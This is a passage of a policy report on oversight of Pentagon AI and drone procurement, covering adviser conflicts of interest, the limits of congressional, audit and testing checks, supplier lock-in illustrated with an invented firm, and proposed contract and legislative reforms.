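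The law covers only some advice and some advisers. If Luckey were a special government employee, a recommendation to buy an Anduril jet would clearly be a particular matter. A recommendation to rely more on uncrewed aircraft in general may be too broad to count, even though Anduril would profit from it. The official who appoints an adviser can also waive the rule in writing. And the law doesn't apply to people who advise the government as industry representatives rather than as government employees.

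Much therefore depends on the advisers' legal status. Demarest's report on the launch of Meridian does not give the legal status of Meridian's three leaders or list any waivers, recusals or financial disclosures. Baker Botts advises companies to check for conflicts of interest before they lend anyone to the Pentagon for BOND, which leaves part of the screening to the companies.

Michael Obadal, the Army's undersecretary, used to be a senior director at Anduril. He promised to stay out of most matters that affect the company's finances and to give up his remaining stock, according to *The Business of Military AI*, a Brennan Center report (Toh and Ayoub, 2026). The Army has also commissioned four technology executives as part-time officers, including Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer. The Army says they won't be involved in its contracts, but they do advise on its AI strategy.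 Marc Andreessen sits on the Defense Policy Board, which advises the Pentagon, and his investment firm helped lead Anduril's $5 billion fundraising in May.

Obadal's promise is the most useful of these safeguards because it is specific enough to check. A promise to stay out of contracts is a weaker safeguard, because a strategy that calls for more planning software will help Palantir no matter who signs the order.

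### What each check can see

Congress has the most power, because it can withhold money or attach conditions to it. It receives budget documents, classified briefings and a yearly list of "other transaction" agreements, the flexible deals that the Pentagon often uses for prototypes. The public doesn't get that list, and the agreements don't appear in USAspending, the main public database of federal contracts.

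Congress doesn't automatically learn which AI systems the military considers risky. A 2024 presidential memorandum required agencies to keep an inventory of high-impact uses but didn't require them to show it to lawmakers. Pentagon policy calls for a senior review of autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon said in 2019 that no weapon had ever needed one. Since 2025, it has had to tell the defense committees when it waives the policy. Toh and Ayoub argue that lawmakers also lack the expertise to use the information they receive, because Congress closed its technology office decades ago and now often relies on industry experts.

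The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. It can examine a program in depth, but it can't stop a purchase, and its findings depend on the quality of the records it gets. It reported that spending through "other transaction" agreements rose from $1.8 billion in 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024. In September 2025 it found that the Pentagon still didn't have reliable data on these agreements. About half of them go to groups of companies that bid together, and the records don't always show how much each member gets.

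The Pentagon's inspector general, who works inside the department, found in 2021 and 2022 that the Pentagon didn't know how many "other transaction" agreements it had, what they were worth or which prototypes had gone into production.

The inspector general also found a problem early in another program. In 2021 the Army gave Microsoft a contract worth up to $22 billion for headsets that show soldiers digital information about their surroundings. A year later, an inspector general's audit reported that officials hadn't set basic measures of whether soldiers would accept the headset. By 2023 the program had cost about $1.5 billion, and most soldiers who tried the headset had reported at least one physical impairment. Anduril took over the program in 2025.

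The weapons testing office, formally the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, checks whether major weapons work under realistic conditions. Hegseth halved its staff in 2025 and ended all its contractor support. The office oversees 268 programs, so each remaining employee has about twice as many to follow. The published figures from the Iran war don't show whether the AI software works, and this office is best placed to find out.

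Some of the testing now involves the people who buy or sell the systems. West both buys small drones and oversees their operational tests. The Pentagon also hired Scale AI, which sells it AI services, to help develop its method for testing language models. Buyers and sellers have less reason than independent testers to publish a bad result, though they can run honest tests and often know the product best.

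Internal reviews still catch serious faults. In September 2025, an Army memo found "critical deficiencies" in a battlefield communications system that Palantir, Anduril, Microsoft and others were developing. The Army had no control over what users could see or do. The Army says it fixed the problems immediately.

Courts hear only the disputes that someone brings, usually a company that has lost business. Palantir's 2016 lawsuit against the Army and Anthropic's 2026 cases show that a determined company can get a hearing. But it is unclear how far companies can challenge "other transaction" awards in court. Judges also rarely examine how the military fights, so a court is unlikely to rule on whether Maven was accurate enough to use in Iran.

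### $245 billion with few details

CSIS warns that Congress would find it hard to oversee the reconciliation money meant for the defense secretary's office. That money comes to $245 billion, which is about 70% of the reconciliation request and more than a quarter of the Pentagon's discretionary budget for 2026.

When the Navy asks for missiles, its budget documents normally show how many it wants, what each costs and what it paid the year before, so a congressional committee can ask why the price has risen. If the Navy wants to move a large sum to another program, it generally needs the committees' approval. The Pentagon's short description of the AI Arsenal doesn't include a unit price for lawmakers to question.

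The $53.6 billion for Drone Dominance comes with more detail, but because it is a single line, the Pentagon could shift money within it without changing the total. For example, it could buy $8 billion of drones, boats and vehicles instead of the planned $16.9 billion and spend the difference on warehouses and containers. If Congress hadn't set limits within the line, it might not learn of the change until the money had been spent.

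The Pentagon could reasonably answer that drone designs change within months, while a budget takes more than a year to prepare, so an account that allowed only one model would force it to buy outdated equipment. Congress has partly accepted this by letting officials manage groups of related programs instead of one program at a time. But the Pentagon could keep this flexibility and still report every quarter what it bought and at what price.

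Even if the reconciliation request fails, the same issue will return with any large fund that Congress approves for the secretary's office.

### Why it is hard to leave a supplier

The Pentagon has less power over a supplier once its own work depends on that supplier's software. The government owns its satellite images and fuel records, but to make them useful in a program like Maven, engineers have to define what each database field means, link records about the same ship or unit, and build the steps that staff follow. If only one company's software can read those definitions, a competitor has to redo that work. The company may also control the interfaces through which other programs connect, so it can decide who gets access and on what terms.

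Suppose that the Army pays Tarn Hill, the invented drone firm, $50 million a year for planning software, and a rival offers an equally good product for $35 million. The Army would save $15 million a year, but it would first have to pay for the change:

| Cost of switching | Closed formats | Open formats and interfaces |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnecting 100 data sources | $30 million | $7.5 million |
| Paying for both systems during the change | $25 million (six months) | $12.5 million (three months) |
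| Retraining 10,000 users | $10 million | $10 million |
| Total | $65 million | $30 million |
| Time for the savings to cover it | 4.3 years | 2 years |

If the Army plans three years ahead, it will stay with Tarn Hill when the formats are closed and leave when they are open. Tarn Hill can also work out that it can charge roughly $22 million a year more than the rival before the Army gains by leaving if the formats are closed, but only $10 million more if they are open. With open formats, it would therefore have to cut its price to about $45 million to keep the Army as a customer.

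Early in the F-35 program, the Pentagon left the fighter's maintenance to its manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, and it has had trouble overseeing repairs and controlling their cost ever since. The slow removal of Claude, for which the Pentagon had several alternatives, suggests that replacing Maven would take much longer.

Several contract terms reduce the risk:

- **Government purpose rights** let the Pentagon give technical data to another company for government work, but not for commercial sale.
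- **Documented interfaces** let other companies' programs connect without the supplier's permission.
- **Data export** covers the definitions and links as well as the raw records, in a format that competitors can read.
- **Handover help** at a price fixed in the original contract stops a departing supplier from charging whatever it likes.
- **A right to repair** gives the military the information and tools to fix equipment itself.

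The best time to get these terms is before the first order, while the supplier still wants the business. "Other transaction" agreements make almost everything negotiable, including ownership of data rights. A skilled official can use that freedom to get better terms, but a rushed one may leave most of the rights with the company.

A dependent buyer also needs to know what the product costs to make. A 1962 law requires contractors to certify their cost data on large contracts that lack real price competition, but Congress has added broad exemptions. One covers "commercial" products, on the theory that other customers keep the price down. The Pentagon has applied it to Maven licenses and to Anduril's drone boats. Palantir sells similar software to businesses, but few of them need to handle classified intelligence or choose targets, so the prices they pay are a poor guide to what the Pentagon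 should pay.

### Proposed changes

Toh and Ayoub want the Pentagon to expand the testing office and negotiate data rights that allow proper audits. They want Congress to require yearly reports on AI risks, create its own team of technology experts and limit the "urgent military need" exception for autonomous weapons. They also propose requiring certified cost data on contracts above $750,000, down from $10 million, and defining "commercial" products more narrowly.

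The lower threshold would burden small firms that have never had to track costs the government's way. But the 1962 law applies only where price competition is inadequate, so it should have little effect on companies that win orders in contests like the Gauntlets. The lower threshold would matter most for awards made without competition, where the risk of overcharging is highest.

Toh and Ayoub's advice on policy has fared worse. In March they asked the White House to tighten the 2024 memorandum on AI in national security, including the waivers that agencies can renew indefinitely. In June President Trump issued his own memorandum, in which he told agencies to adopt AI faster.

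The House and Senate versions of the 2027 defense authorization act, neither of which has become law, both include a right to repair and make government purpose rights the default, according to *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026). The Senate version defines those rights more narrowly and doesn't settle how they apply to subcontractors and commercial suppliers. That could leave a large gap, because much of the software in a weapon comes from these companies.

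The two bills differ more on how to supervise the Pentagon. The House would exempt commercial products from more contract rules and speed up earlier reforms. The Senate would require more reports and restrict some officials' travel until they meet set goals. It would also delay a central office for judging what counts as commercial until the Pentagon has better standards. Field sees frustration in both chambers that the Pentagon hasn't fully used its existing flexible buying powers.

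### The danger of buying too slowly

Hegseth said in November 2025 that the Pentagon would "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". He meant that it would rather waste some money on failed products than send troops to fight with old ones. Sankar, a Palantir executive, goes further, arguing that the West has already lost its ability to deter China because of regulation and bureaucracy. He has an interest in faster buying, and it's hard to test whether a country has been deterred.

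The Minab school strike is better evidence of the harm that delay can cause. If the replacement for the old target database had arrived on time, it might have linked the analyst's note about the site to the official record. The new software alone might not have saved the school, but the delay left people with one more error to catch.

Buying quickly has also led to failures. Some AI-powered drones that American startups sent to Ukraine couldn't fly as far as advertised, and jamming easily defeated them. The Army lost years as well as money on its headset because officials hadn't decided what would count as success.

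Some checks take much longer than others. Writing detailed requirements for a new weapon can take years, and Hegseth has abolished the process that produced many of them. The first Gauntlet tested 25 companies' drones in weeks, before the Pentagon placed its orders. A contract clause that guarantees data export needs no field test, though a supplier may ask for a higher price.
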